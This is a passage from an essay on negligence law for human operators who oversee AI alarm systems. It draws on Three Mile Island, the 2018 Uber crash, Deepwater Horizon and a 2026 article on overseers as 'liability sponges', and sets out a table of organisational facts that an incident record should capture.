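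One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and received much of the early blame.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 article for Harvard's law and technology journal, Htin shares Green's doubt that people can reliably catch a machine's errors. Htin argues that a law requiring them to do so puts the human overseer in breach almost by default, making the overseer a "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

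Under the Learned Hand formula, the burden of the precaution becomes almost infinite when an AI finds patterns that no person can see. Htin would therefore move much of the duty to deployers and developers. Deployers would have to design the work around human limits and train people to handle the AI's failures. Courts would presume developers negligent if their systems caused unexplained harm, unless the developers showed that they had followed a recognised risk standard. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures after it went into use.

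How well this argument fits a control room depends on whether the operator can check the alert. The reactor's operator could have checked the warning against the separate gauge. If the monitor had reported only an unusual pattern across 200 sensors, the operator would have had no practical way to check it. A weakness of Htin's proposal is that a developer could follow a standard on paper and still sell a poor monitor.

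Employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the company usually pays the damages. Companies can face criminal charges too, and BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over *Deepwater Horizon*. But the only people prosecutors charged over the explosion itself were BP's two supervisors on the rig. Prosecutors later dropped the manslaughter charges, one supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other. Even when the company pays the damages, an operator can lose a job and a reputation and spend several years being prosecuted.

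To prevent this, the record has to include the organisation's decisions as well as the operator's. The next table adds facts to the reactor example.

| What the record should show | That night on the reactor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time and workload | The operator was also running a second unit because a colleague was ill | Staff rota and alarm log |
| History of the warning | The same meter had caused three false alerts that month, and a repair request was six weeks old | AI log and maintenance system |
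| State of the other protections | The supervisor let the bypass run past its limit, and the handover notes implied that the trip was working | Bypass log and shift notes |
| Practice | The operator had last rehearsed a cooling failure 19 months earlier | Training records |
| Real authority to stop | Managers had criticised another operator for a needless stop in the spring | Stop reviews and staff interviews |
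| Choices about the AI | An engineer had lowered the warning threshold, which increased false alerts, without telling the shifts | Change records |

The operator should not have to collect any of this. Software can attach most of it to the entry automatically, and should do so for every serious dismissal, because managers have less reason to look for an old repair request once it is evidence against them. The operator should also be able to get a copy.

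The same facts can count against an operator. If the rota shows a full crew on a quiet night, the meter had never given a false alert, and the operator had practised handling this fault the week before, then dismissing the warning without looking at the gauge was probably the operator's own failure.
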